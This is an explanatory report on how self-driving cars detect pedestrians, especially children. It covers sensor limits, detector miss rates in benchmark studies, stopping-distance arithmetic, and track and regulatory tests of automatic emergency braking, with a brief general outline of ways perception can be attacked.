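# How self-driving cars fail to perceive pedestrians and children, and how their perception can be attacked

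## How a self-driving car perceives a pedestrian and decides to brake

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, based on data from sensors mounted on its body. Waymo, the best-known operator, runs such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel, and they have driven more than 200 million miles this way (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Pedestrians have no metal shell around them, so their safety depends heavily on whether the car detects them and stops. The car can fail to do so even when nothing is broken and nobody is interfering, and an attacker can deliberately cause some of the same failures. Knowing how the car gets from sensing a pedestrian to braking helps explain both kinds of failure.

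### Who is driving

People use "self-driving" for two different arrangements. In driver assistance, the system steers or brakes while a human driver remains responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task with no human driver responsible, in practice only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times its maker designed it for. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the industry's vocabulary, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, for which SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request, but at Level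 4, which includes Waymo's taxis, nobody has to.

SAE International does not classify automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it steps in only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American Automobile Association (AAA), treats it as driver assistance that brakes when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. A poor result for such a system therefore reflects how a last-moment backup performs. A driverless car has no human to catch its mistakes, but it can start slowing much earlier, so findings about one kind of system can't be assumed to apply to the other.

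### What each sensor measures

Take one pedestrian, a child 1.1 m tall, standing at the kerb 40 m ahead and about to step out.

A camera records reflected light, capturing colour and outline in enough detail for software to tell a child from a litter bin. Cameras are inexpensive, but they do not measure distance. Software has to estimate it from geometry, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Low sun, glare, fog and raindrops on the lens all degrade the image.

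Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that hits the child returns in about a quarter of a millionth of a second, and many pulses together produce a cloud of 3D points. Lidar doesn't need daylight. But *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, reports that the points are sparse, with gaps between scanning layers, and that dark or mirror-like surfaces return the pulses poorly. A small body far away may produce only a handful of points. Rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses and shorten the range.

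Radar does the same job with radio waves. It also measures an object's speed directly, and it works in the dark and in most weather. Its coarse resolution limits how well it can classify objects, as *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) explains. Metal returns a strong echo and wood almost none, so a child beside a parked van may produce a faint return next to a very strong one. Reflections off nearby surfaces can also make radar detect objects that aren't there.

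Reviews often grade each sensor in a word or two, and their grades don't always match. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates cameras "poor" at night, while *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* rates them "medium", probably because hardware varies a lot. Waymo (2026) says its new 17-megapixel cameras can pick out detail in deep shadow while facing high beams, but it is describing its own product and gives no measurements. In bad weather, *All You Need for Object Detection* rates both camera and lidar "poor" and only radar "very good". A car with all three sensors may therefore rely mostly on radar in heavy rain or fog, even though radar is the least able of the three to tell a person from a post.

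Carmakers have argued for years over whether cameras alone are enough. Waymo (2024) fits 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, and the company now says its mileage has settled the question in favour of the combination. Those miles are evidence that the combination can work, but we can't tell from them how a camera-only car would have done on the same roads.

Most of the weaknesses above occur in equipment that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out a child against low sun. The standard ISO 21448 covers these weaknesses, while ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a cracked lens or a fading laser. An attacker can also deceive each of the three sensors.

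### From sensor readings to the brakes

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where those objects will go, a planner chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes to follow them. In parallel, the car works out its own position.

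Perception begins with a detector, a trained model that draws a box around each candidate pedestrian and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. If a child at the kerb scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 discards the child's box. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps it, along with the box around any signpost or shadow that scores 0.35. A lower threshold therefore reduces the miss rate, the share of pedestrians present that the detector fails to mark, but adds false alarms, which can make the car brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind.

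Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained 44 detectors and tested them on a public set of street images, separately analyzing 348 clearly visible pedestrians close enough to matter for emergency braking. For each detector, they found the highest threshold at which it missed the fewest of these pedestrians. At that threshold, even the detector with the fewest "ghost detections" (boxes with no pedestrian nearby) produced 0.48 per image, or about one in every two images. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed one of the 348 pedestrians with the threshold at 0.01. The test used single images, whereas a car has a stream of images and other sensors, and its later processing stages exist partly to remove ghost detections.

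Sensor fusion combines camera, lidar and radar data into one estimate. If the camera gives a child a low confidence score but the lidar has a child-sized cluster of points in the same place, the two together may be enough to detect the child. Fusion goes wrong when it gives the most weight to a sensor that is mistaken. Possenti and colleagues note that it can also mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one.

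Tracking links detections from successive frames into one object with a history and a speed. Zhang and colleagues observe that trackers tolerate occasional misses, so if the detector misses the child in one frame, the track continues from the earlier ones. Tracking also delays the car's first response to a new object, because the object generally has to persist over several frames before the car acts on it. At ten frames per second, three frames would take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels more than 3 m.

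The car then predicts the child's path by extending the track into the future, which also magnifies any error in the track. An error of half a metre per second in the child's walking speed becomes 1.5 m after three seconds, easily enough to place the child in the lane instead of at the kerb. The planner uses this prediction to choose what the car does, and with a child at the kerb, a sensible plan may be to slow down before the child steps into the road.

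Real systems have been moving away from this chain of separate steps. Waymo has merged many specialised modules into fewer, larger models, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines data from the three sensors over time and another that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. The system still produces an explicit list of objects, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, with single networks that run from raw sensor data to steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Those networks must still detect and predict, but engineers may find no separate part to inspect for either task. Waymo, a competitor, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo's own final check can reject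 a bad path around a child the system knows about, but it cannot account for a child who appears in none of its inputs.

### Stopping distance and image size

Whether all this happens soon enough comes down to a short formula:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Reaction time here is the time from when the child comes into view to when the brakes are fully on. *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems* (Taylor, 2024) uses the same definition for cars on a test track, starting the clock when a dummy emerges from behind a fence. If the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the car decelerates at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, a car going 17 mph (7.6 m/s) travels 3.8 m before it brakes and 4.1 m while braking, about 8 m in all. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s) it travels 5.6 m and then 8.9 m, or 14.5 m in all. Speed increases by about half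 between these two cases, but stopping distance increases by more than four fifths because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 45 mph the car needs 39 m to stop.

The distance needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Feifel and colleagues allow 22 m from 30 km/h (about 19 mph), where the values above would give 9 m. They assume a slightly quicker reaction (0.4 seconds) but a slippery road, and they add 6 m for a safety gap and the distance from the car's rear axle to its front.

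How large the child appears at a given distance follows from the geometry of a simple camera, which Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, an early and influential benchmark study, write as:

height in pixels ≈ true height × focal length in pixels ÷ distance

Their camera had a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, so at 40 m the 1.1 m child is about 28 pixels tall in the image and a 1.75 m adult about 44. The people labelling the images had trouble identifying pedestrians reliably below 30 pixels. The child is already below that height at 40 m, while the adult doesn't drop below it until 58 m.

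Taken together, the two formulas mean that a faster car has to react from farther away, where a child appears smaller in the image. A car at 25 mph can wait to react until the child is 14.5 m away and about 76 pixels tall. A car at 45 mph has to start reacting at 39 m, when the child is only 28 pixels tall. The camera used for these figures recorded only 640 by 480 pixels, and current ones do far better, but on any camera a child appears 63% as tall as an adult at the same distance. Studies find that detectors miss children more often than adults, and size is an obvious possible cause.

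### Four ways to fail a pedestrian

Each failure along this path has one of four outcomes. An attack has to produce one of the same outcomes, and it acts on the same parts of the system.

| Outcome | How it happens by accident | How an attacker causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses the person | A small figure in poor light scores below the threshold | A hiding attack makes a real person go undetected |
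| The system misidentifies the person | An unusual posture or outfit leads to the wrong label | A misleading input pushes the detector towards the wrong label |
| The system detects the person too late | A parked vehicle blocks the view | An attack slows the perception software down |
| The system detects the person in time and responds badly | Prediction expects the person to wait, and the person walks | False objects or shifted positions lead the planner to a harmful manoeuvre |

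Misidentifying a pedestrian causes errors in prediction and planning. If the software labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, it will predict movement along the road at cycling speed, and the planner will leave room in the wrong place.

Obstacles often block the view of pedestrians. In the Los Angeles street video that Dollár and colleagues labelled, 70% of pedestrians were at least partly hidden in one or more frames, mostly from the feet up. This is worse for children because they are shorter. When the line of sight is level, a bonnet 0.9 m high hides about half of a 1.75 m adult and four fifths of a 1.1 m child.

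It can be hard to tell whether a car detected a pedestrian too late or responded badly. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to the company's account in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. With the deceleration assumed above, a car at 6 mph needs another half metre to stop. The SUV appears to have hidden the child, but the notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), also records other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver slows down in such a place before any particular child appears. On that view, the failure, if there was one, began with the car's choice of speed.

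The tracking and sensor fusion that help correct accidental errors also hinder attacks. Tracking may filter out a deception that lasts one frame, and fusion with the camera may correct one that fools only the lidar. Zhang and colleagues stress that success against one component does not guarantee harm on the road, so it matters whether an experiment reports model-level success, where one component gives a wrong output, or system-level success, where the whole car behaves differently. Attacks differ from accidental errors in that the attacker chooses the place, the time and how long to continue.

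Researchers study these failures with several methods, each of which covers only part of the path from perception to braking. Image benchmarks count the pedestrians a detector misses, without testing a car. Track tests drive complete cars towards dummies, mostly to evaluate driver assistance. Crash investigations reconstruct single events in detail, while fleet records cover millions of miles with much less detail about each event. Laboratory attacks show what can fool a sensor or a model, and tests on commercial cars show which of these attacks still work on a complete vehicle. Intrusions through software and networks can bypass perception entirely. Experiments on defences measure what helps, often against attacks the designers already knew about. Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, have to draw on all of this evidence, and regulators must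 then decide whether it is enough to allow the car on the road.

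## Benchmark studies of which pedestrians detectors miss

To build an image benchmark, researchers collect street images, usually from a camera on a moving vehicle, and annotators draw a box around each pedestrian. The detector then draws boxes on the same images. Under the usual convention, a pedestrian counts as detected if one of the detector's boxes overlaps the annotator's box by more than 50% (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together), and as missed otherwise. To compare groups, researchers label each annotated box, for example as "child" or "adult", and calculate a miss rate for each label.

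Benchmark testing is cheap and endangers no one, but a miss rate means little without the confidence threshold used. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran one pedestrian detector, ALFNet, on the same images at several thresholds. The detector missed 7% of people when they kept every box and 61% when they kept only boxes scoring at least 0.75. Comparing two groups at the same threshold is more reliable than quoting either group's rate alone, though the size of the gap also changes with the threshold.

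*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), an early comparison by age, tested 33 detection methods on photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 best performers. On average, those 24 missed children 1.4 times as often as adults, a difference of about 7 percentage points in miss rate.

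However, only about 41 of the test set's 589 boxes (7%) showed children. One child changes the miss rate for children by more than 2 points, so a 7-point gap amounts to about three children. The agreement among the 24 methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same 41 boxes, and a few hard-to-detect children could have raised every method's miss rate. Brandão assigned all the labels alone, and the photographs did not come from driving.

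The best method overall missed children almost twice as often as adults, one of the widest relative gaps, but it still detected more of the children than the runner-up did. A carmaker that picked the detector with the smallest relative gap could therefore end up with one that misses more children.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Two annotators independently labelled the age and gender of pedestrians in 8,311 images from four public driving datasets, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, since they couldn't judge the others reliably. This produced 20,115 age labels, 19,524 for adults and 591 for children.

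The team then ran eight detectors that other researchers had published between 2015 and 2021. The first four in the table detect many kinds of object, and the last four specialise in pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
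| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, both overall and in each of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of those combinations. Even Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which missed only about one adult in 20, missed more than one child in four.

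In Li and colleagues' tests, the detectors also did much worse at night for everybody, and missed most of the children. On average, the miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. Li and colleagues concluded that darkness makes the children's disadvantage worse, because the gap grew from 22.5 points to 25.5, but the evidence for this is weak. The night-time percentages for children are all multiples of 1/71, which means they come from just 71 boxes, so the margin of error for any one detector is about 11 points either way. In relative terms the disadvantage shrank, from 2.2 times the adult miss rate to 1.7 times.

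The detectors behind that average differed widely. ALFNet's miss rate for adults rose from 27% to 65% after dark, while Faster R-CNN's rose only from 4.5% to 7.3%. The results for rain are even less informative because, judging by the percentages, they cover only about 20 children.

### The skin-tone gap that went away

The title of the first version came from a different finding, that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. The gap widened from 7.14 points by day to 9.86 at night. In a later version, detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people overall, a difference of 0.44 points in the opposite direction. Press reports still repeat the 7.52-point figure.

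The tables for individual detectors show that the change came mostly from two of the eight, YOLOX and RetinaNet. In the first version's results for dry weather, YOLOX missed 34% of dark-skinned people and 6.5% of light-skinned people, and RetinaNet missed 33% and 9%. These two detectors accounted for almost nine tenths of the average gap. None of the other six had a gap above 4.3 percentage points, and two of them missed light-skinned people more often. In the later version's results for weather without rain, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed fewer than 4% of dark-skinned people, while the figures for the other six barely changed. This suggests an error in how the team first ran or scored the two models, rather than an effect of skin tone on detection.

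The age gap remained after the same correction, rising from 19.67 points in the first version to 20.14 in the later one. YOLOX's miss rates fell for both adults and children, but fell more for adults, so its gap grew.

The corrected figures show no consistent gap by skin tone across these eight detectors. CSP missed dark-skinned people 3.4 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, while RetinaNet missed light-skinned people 3.9 points more often. The study therefore gives no good reason to keep quoting the 7.5-point figure. It also doesn't prove that detectors treat all skin tones equally, because only one of the four datasets had skin-tone labels, and those labels covered 789 dark-skinned people.

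### Size, posture and hidden legs

Most researchers first look to size to explain why detectors miss children. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. The study did not compare children and adults who are equally tall in the image, which would be necessary to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between them.

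The 50-pixel minimum could also make the published gap understate children's disadvantage at a given distance. With the simple camera from the previous section, a 1.1 m child is 50 pixels tall at 22 m and a 1.75 m adult at 35 m. Between those distances, the rule counts the adults and leaves out the children, who are harder to detect. The distances vary between real cameras, but any minimum height in pixels has this effect.

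Khoshkdahan and colleagues did check for size, although they were studying posture, not age. They used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, all more than 60 pixels tall, with annotations marking the position and visibility of 17 body points such as ankles and elbows. Software used these points to work out whether each person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. The annotations also gave the direction the person faced. The team then ran eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose model from 2025.

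At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with straight legs together than for people in a walking stance, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow. It was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car. The side view matters most for safety because a person crossing the road usually appears side-on.

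The team repeated the analysis on only the people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the total. Every gap kept its direction, and the averages for posture and viewing angle shifted by less than 1.5 points, so small image size can't fully explain these gaps. The control is coarse, since people above 110 pixels still vary a lot in height, and it covers only posture. The dataset has no age labels, so the age gap might not hold under the same check.

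Hidden body parts had a larger effect than posture. Miss rates averaged 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was out of view than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. These figures overlap, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides the knees as well. Even so, they suggest a particular risk for children, who are short enough for a parked car to cover most of the body. Li and colleagues excluded people with much of the body out of view, so their 20-point gap leaves out much of this problem.

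Brandão suggested posture as another reason, since children run, play and bend down more than adults do. Later results give this idea little support, because detectors did better on pedestrians with bent knees and elbows. A running child may therefore be easier to detect than one standing still at the kerb. But the comparison did not include crouching or sitting on the ground, where the outline differs much more from a walking adult's.

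### Few children in the data

Detectors learn from examples, and driving datasets contain few children. In the images that Li and colleagues labelled, children made up 2.9% of the people with age labels. Brandão notes that 18% of people in France were under 15 in 2018, and adds that many children are in school during working hours, when survey cars may be recording. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, partly because the minimum height in pixels removes more children than adults. Li and colleagues also counted people in test images, not training images, but the imbalance is probably similar in the training images if they come from similar streets.

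Scarcity is a plausible cause of the age gap, but it doesn't by itself predict which people a detector misses. In the posture study, the detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though straight arms were three times as common. People seen from the side and from behind appeared in almost equal numbers, yet the gap between them was more than 6 points. The outline of the body evidently matters too.

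The standard benchmark for nuScenes, a widely used dataset with lidar and camera data, merges adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one "pedestrian" class. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out that adults dominate that class, so a detector can get a high pedestrian score while detecting children poorly.

### Lidar and combined sensors

All the age comparisons so far used only camera images, and a car with lidar might do better. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) scored detectors separately on each of the original nuScenes labels, and an updated version includes detectors from 2026. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects of a given class and raises fewer false alarms.

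A lidar-only detector, CenterPoint, scored 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children. The study's best method for combining lidar with a camera scored 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children. Its scores fell sharply with distance, from 90.2 for adults and 37.0 for children within 30 m of the car to 63.9 and 1.5 beyond 30 m. A newer combined detector, CCF, scored only 8.1 for children within 30 m.

The score counts a child as missed if the detector draws an accurate box but labels it "adult", so lidar's score of 0.1 does not mean that it misses 99.9% of children. Ma and colleagues also report a more lenient score, which ignores cases where the detector labels an adult "child" and raises the combined method's figure from 32.1 to 44.7. The lenient score still counts a child labeled "adult" as missed, though that is the mistake we would most like to know about.

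Another of their experiments suggests that lidar usually does detect these objects. Their method keeps an object only if the lidar detector has drawn a box around it, and uses the camera's label when the two sensors disagree. When the team replaced the camera detector's output with the annotators' boxes, the average score for the rarest classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The lidar detector must therefore have boxed most of those objects, often under the wrong label. The average also includes strollers and other rare classes, so the finding may not hold for children.

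Labelling a child as an adult is a much smaller error for a car than not detecting the child at all. The planner still receives an obstacle with a position and speed, but the car may predict that the child will move like an adult and be less prepared for a sudden run into the road.

Ma and colleagues discard any camera detection without a matching lidar box, reasoning that lidar detectors already find nearly everything. In *FOMO-3D* (2026), Yang and Tu, of the self-driving company Waabi, and their colleagues reject that assumption for small or distant objects that return few laser points. Their detector uses the camera to propose objects that lidar may have missed. Ma and colleagues' own examples of failure support this caution. In two of them, the camera detector found cars that were mostly out of view, but the lidar detector missed them, so the combined system discarded the correct detections.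 It would also discard the detection of a child whom only the camera had found.

Both teams improved their results on rare classes by using large image collections from outside the driving datasets, which supports the view that a scarcity of training examples is part of the cause. Experiments on defences can test whether such remedies close the gap for children.

### Pedestrians close enough to matter

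A miss is most dangerous when the car must brake immediately, but benchmarks usually give every pedestrian equal weight. The researchers who trained the 44 detectors described in the previous section argue that this distorts the results. The usual headline score averages the miss rate over several thresholds and covers only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. In the images they used, most of these people are well beyond the car's braking distance. They counted 1,269 pedestrians in the background and 348 in the foreground.

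The detectors missed background pedestrians two to three times as often as foreground ones. The team had built the detectors on four network designs, and the ranking of these designs changed when the team counted only foreground misses and ghost detections. The design with the worst average on the usual score moved up to second, almost level with the best, while the one that had been second came last. A developer who relied on the usual score could easily choose the wrong detector for emergency braking.

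How serious the age gap is depends on how far away the children missed in Li and colleagues' images were. A slow car would have had time to detect distant children later, so the result is far more alarming if many of the missed children were close. Li and colleagues had age labels but did not separate near pedestrians from far ones in this way. The study of 44 detectors did, but it had no age labels. Reporting miss rates by both age and distance would be straightforward and more informative than another overall miss rate.

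The boundary also depends on speed. The researchers set it for a car travelling at 30 km/h, but a car at 72 km/h (45 mph) would already have to brake for some of the children they count as background.

### From one image to a moving car

All these miss rates are for single images. Suppose a detector misses 20% of children in any one frame, and the car fails to respond only if the detector misses the same child in five consecutive frames, or half a second at ten frames per second.

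If a detector misses 20% of children and each frame is an independent chance, the probability that it misses a child in five frames in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But a detector would also have a 20% miss rate if it found the same four children out of five in every frame and never found the fifth. The probability of five misses in a row for a child picked at random would then be 20%, more than 600 times higher.

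The truth probably lies between these extremes, and even a modest share of children whom the detector never finds would account for most long runs of misses. Suppose the detector never finds one child in ten, and misses each of the others independently in 11% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but the probability of five misses in a row is now 10%, nearly all of it from the children the detector never finds.

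The same uncertainty affects the gap between children and adults. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of about 44% for children and 24% for adults, a ratio of less than two. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing someone in five frames in a row would be 1.6% for a child and 0.08% for an adult, a ratio of more than 20. If detectors missed the same people in every frame, the ratio would stay below two, but far more people of both ages would go undetected. Miss rates measured on single images don't show which case is closer to reality.

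Some causes of error, such as a flicker of glare, pass quickly. Others, such as darkness, dark clothing or a parked van, can easily last half a second. However, Brandão observes that an approaching car's cameras capture the same pedestrian repeatedly from closer up, so a child too small to detect in one frame may be large enough a second later. The dangerous errors are those that last until the car no longer has room to stop.

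### What this means for cars on the road

These percentages don't apply directly to a driverless taxi, whose system could miss far fewer children than any detector in the table. The detectors are public research models, and the largest age comparison used models from 2021 or earlier. A taxi company trains its own models on its own recordings, chooses its own thresholds, and usually adds tracking and more sensors. Ma and colleagues warn that detection scores do not fully reflect how a whole vehicle performs.

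The finding that detectors miss children more often than adults is more likely to carry over to commercial self-driving cars than the exact size of the gap. A child's body is small for every sensor, parked cars hide more of it, and ordinary traffic provides few examples for training. A company can collect more examples and fit better cameras, but the difference in body size will remain. The benchmarks can also be too optimistic, because their age comparisons mostly leave out people who are far away or partly hidden.

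It is therefore reasonable to assume that a detector finds children less reliably than adults until its developer shows otherwise, and a good overall score for pedestrians does not show this. A more useful measure would be the share of children whom the complete system, at the thresholds it uses on the road, has not detected by the time the car must begin to brake. To calculate it, a company would need age labels on its own driving records. Outsiders can partly test this on a track by measuring whether the car stops for child dummies.

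## Track tests with adult and child dummies

In a track test, a driver holds a production car at a set speed, without braking, while a moving platform carries a dummy into the car's path. Instruments record when the car gives a warning, when it starts to brake, and its speed if it hits the dummy. The result depends on the whole system, from sensors to brakes, whereas a miss rate measured on images covers only the detector. Most of these tests evaluate automatic emergency braking, the last-moment backup for a human driver.

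### A child between parked cars

For AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), engineers tested four 2019 saloons. In one scenario, two parked cars stood 5 feet apart beside the test lane, and a child dummy came out from between them at 3.1 mph. The approaching car had 1.5 to 2 seconds before impact. These are the results at 20 mph:

| Car | Runs | Runs with a warning | Collisions | Speed at impact (mph) |
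|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7.2, 10.7 and 20.4 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16.6 to 20.5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 18.8 to 20.0 |
| Toyota Camry | 4 | 0 | 4 | 19.8 to 20.2 |

The cars hit the child dummy in 17 of 19 runs. Only the Accord and the Malibu braked often enough to be tested at 30 mph, and they hit the dummy in all ten runs at that speed.

AAA assumed that a human driver would struggle here too, but stopping from 20 mph was physically possible. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the first section, a car at that speed needs about 10 m to stop and has 13 m, the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds. At 30 mph it needs 19.5 m and has only 20 m.

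The Accord's results depended on small differences in when it braked. It stopped in the two runs where it began braking 20 to 21 feet from the child dummy. In two others it began about a quarter of a second later, at 12 to 13 feet, and hit the dummy at 7 and 11 mph.

The Malibu failed differently, warning the driver in every run but barely slowing down. The warnings came on average 30 feet from the child, far enough away for prompt, hard braking to stop the car. The car may have required a more confident detection to brake than to warn, since braking hard for nothing is more dangerous than a false warning. An image benchmark would probably have counted the child as detected.

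The Camry stopped in all five runs for an adult dummy crossing in the open at 20 mph, but did not react at all to the child dummy that came out from between parked cars. The child was both smaller than the adult and hidden until the last moment, so the failure may not reflect the age gap seen in the image benchmarks. According to the Camry's manual, the system might miss pedestrians running out from behind a vehicle. Sending an adult dummy out from between the same cars would have helped separate the effect of size from that of being hidden.

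At 20 mph, the four cars together avoided 40% of collisions with an adult crossing the road. After turning right, none of the cars slowed in any run for an adult crossing the side road. AAA called the systems "ineffective" at night.

### Night tests and reflective clothing

Night-time performance has since improved. AAA repeated the night test at 25 mph for its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), using 2024 and 2025 versions of the same four models. The cars avoided 60% of collisions, up from none in 2019. AAA used only an adult dummy this time, so the evaluation did not update the earlier result for children.

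The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, originally rated pedestrian braking only in daylight, with scenarios that included a child darting out between parked cars, according to Consumer Reports' *Cars Make Progress in Pedestrian Detection*. In its later night tests, cars responded later and slowed less with low beams than with high beams or in daylight. On public roads, pedestrian braking reduces the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but researchers found no reduction on unlit roads at night.

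In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested for IIHS whether better lighting or more conspicuous clothing would help the braking systems. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk, with no street lighting and at two levels of lighting. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person.

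The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of 53 trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% of 55 and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the Honda and the Mazda had radar.

Reflective clothing affected the cars in different ways:

- **Honda CR-V:** With low beams and no street lighting, it did not slow down whatever the dummy wore. Under street lighting it slowed for black and white clothes, but never for the jacket or the strips.
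- **Mazda CX-5:** On an unlit road it lost 30% of its speed for black clothes and 53% for the jacket. Under the brighter street lighting the order reversed, with 84% for black and 62% for the jacket. It never slowed for the strips.
- **Subaru Forester:** It stopped in every trial except one, in which the dummy wore the strips.

IIHS announced the study under the title *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The title fits the results for the strips, but the jacket helped the Mazda in the dark. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the body into segments that the software did not recognise as a person. They ran at most three trials per combination and no statistical tests, so small differences mean little. However, it is hard to attribute to chance that a car braked for black clothes and never for strips.

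The strips in this study were on black clothing, whereas road workers wear them on bright fluorescent material. Kidd and Spivey left open whether fluorescent material would avoid the problem. AAA's 2025 tests, which used a full road-worker-style high-visibility outfit, suggest that it doesn't always. In daylight, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with the dummy in this outfit. At night, the outfit's effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

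### Euro NCAP's hidden child

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe a safety rating of up to five stars, now runs its hidden-child test at night as well as by day. Under its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy runs out from behind a small dark car with a dark SUV parked behind it. The car being tested approaches at 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph). This scenario carries half the points for pedestrians crossing ahead of the car.

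The scenario has 36 combinations of speed, impact point and lighting. The carmaker predicts the result for each, and the laboratory tests a random selection, normally five by day and five at night. A car that starts at 60 km/h and hits the child dummy at 10 km/h or less still gets three quarters of the credit for that combination.

MobiFlip's *Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) reports that in the latest round, published on November 18, 2026, nine of ten cars received five stars and the Nissan Leaf received four. iMagazine's *Testy Euro NCAP* (2026) attributes the Leaf's lost star to a lack of radar sensors. The stars also cover how well a car protects its occupants, so a buyer can't tell from a five-star rating whether the car stopped for the child dummy.

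### The US braking standard

Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but the US standard FMVSS 127 will make pedestrian braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks. The regulator NHTSA adopted it in May 2024. The car must avoid touching the dummy in each of these scenarios:

| Scenario | Dummy | Highest test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks across from the right | Adult | 60 km/h (37 mph) | Day and night |
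| Runs across from the left | Adult | 60 km/h (37 mph) | Day |
| Stands in the car's path | Adult | 55 km/h (34 mph) | Day and night |
| Walks ahead in the car's path | Adult | 65 km/h (40 mph) | Day and night |
| Runs out from behind two parked cars | Child | 50 km/h (31 mph) | Day |

The child test is stricter than Euro NCAP's because it allows no contact, but easier because its top speed is lower and it isn't run at night. An amendment described in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the standard's setup for this test.

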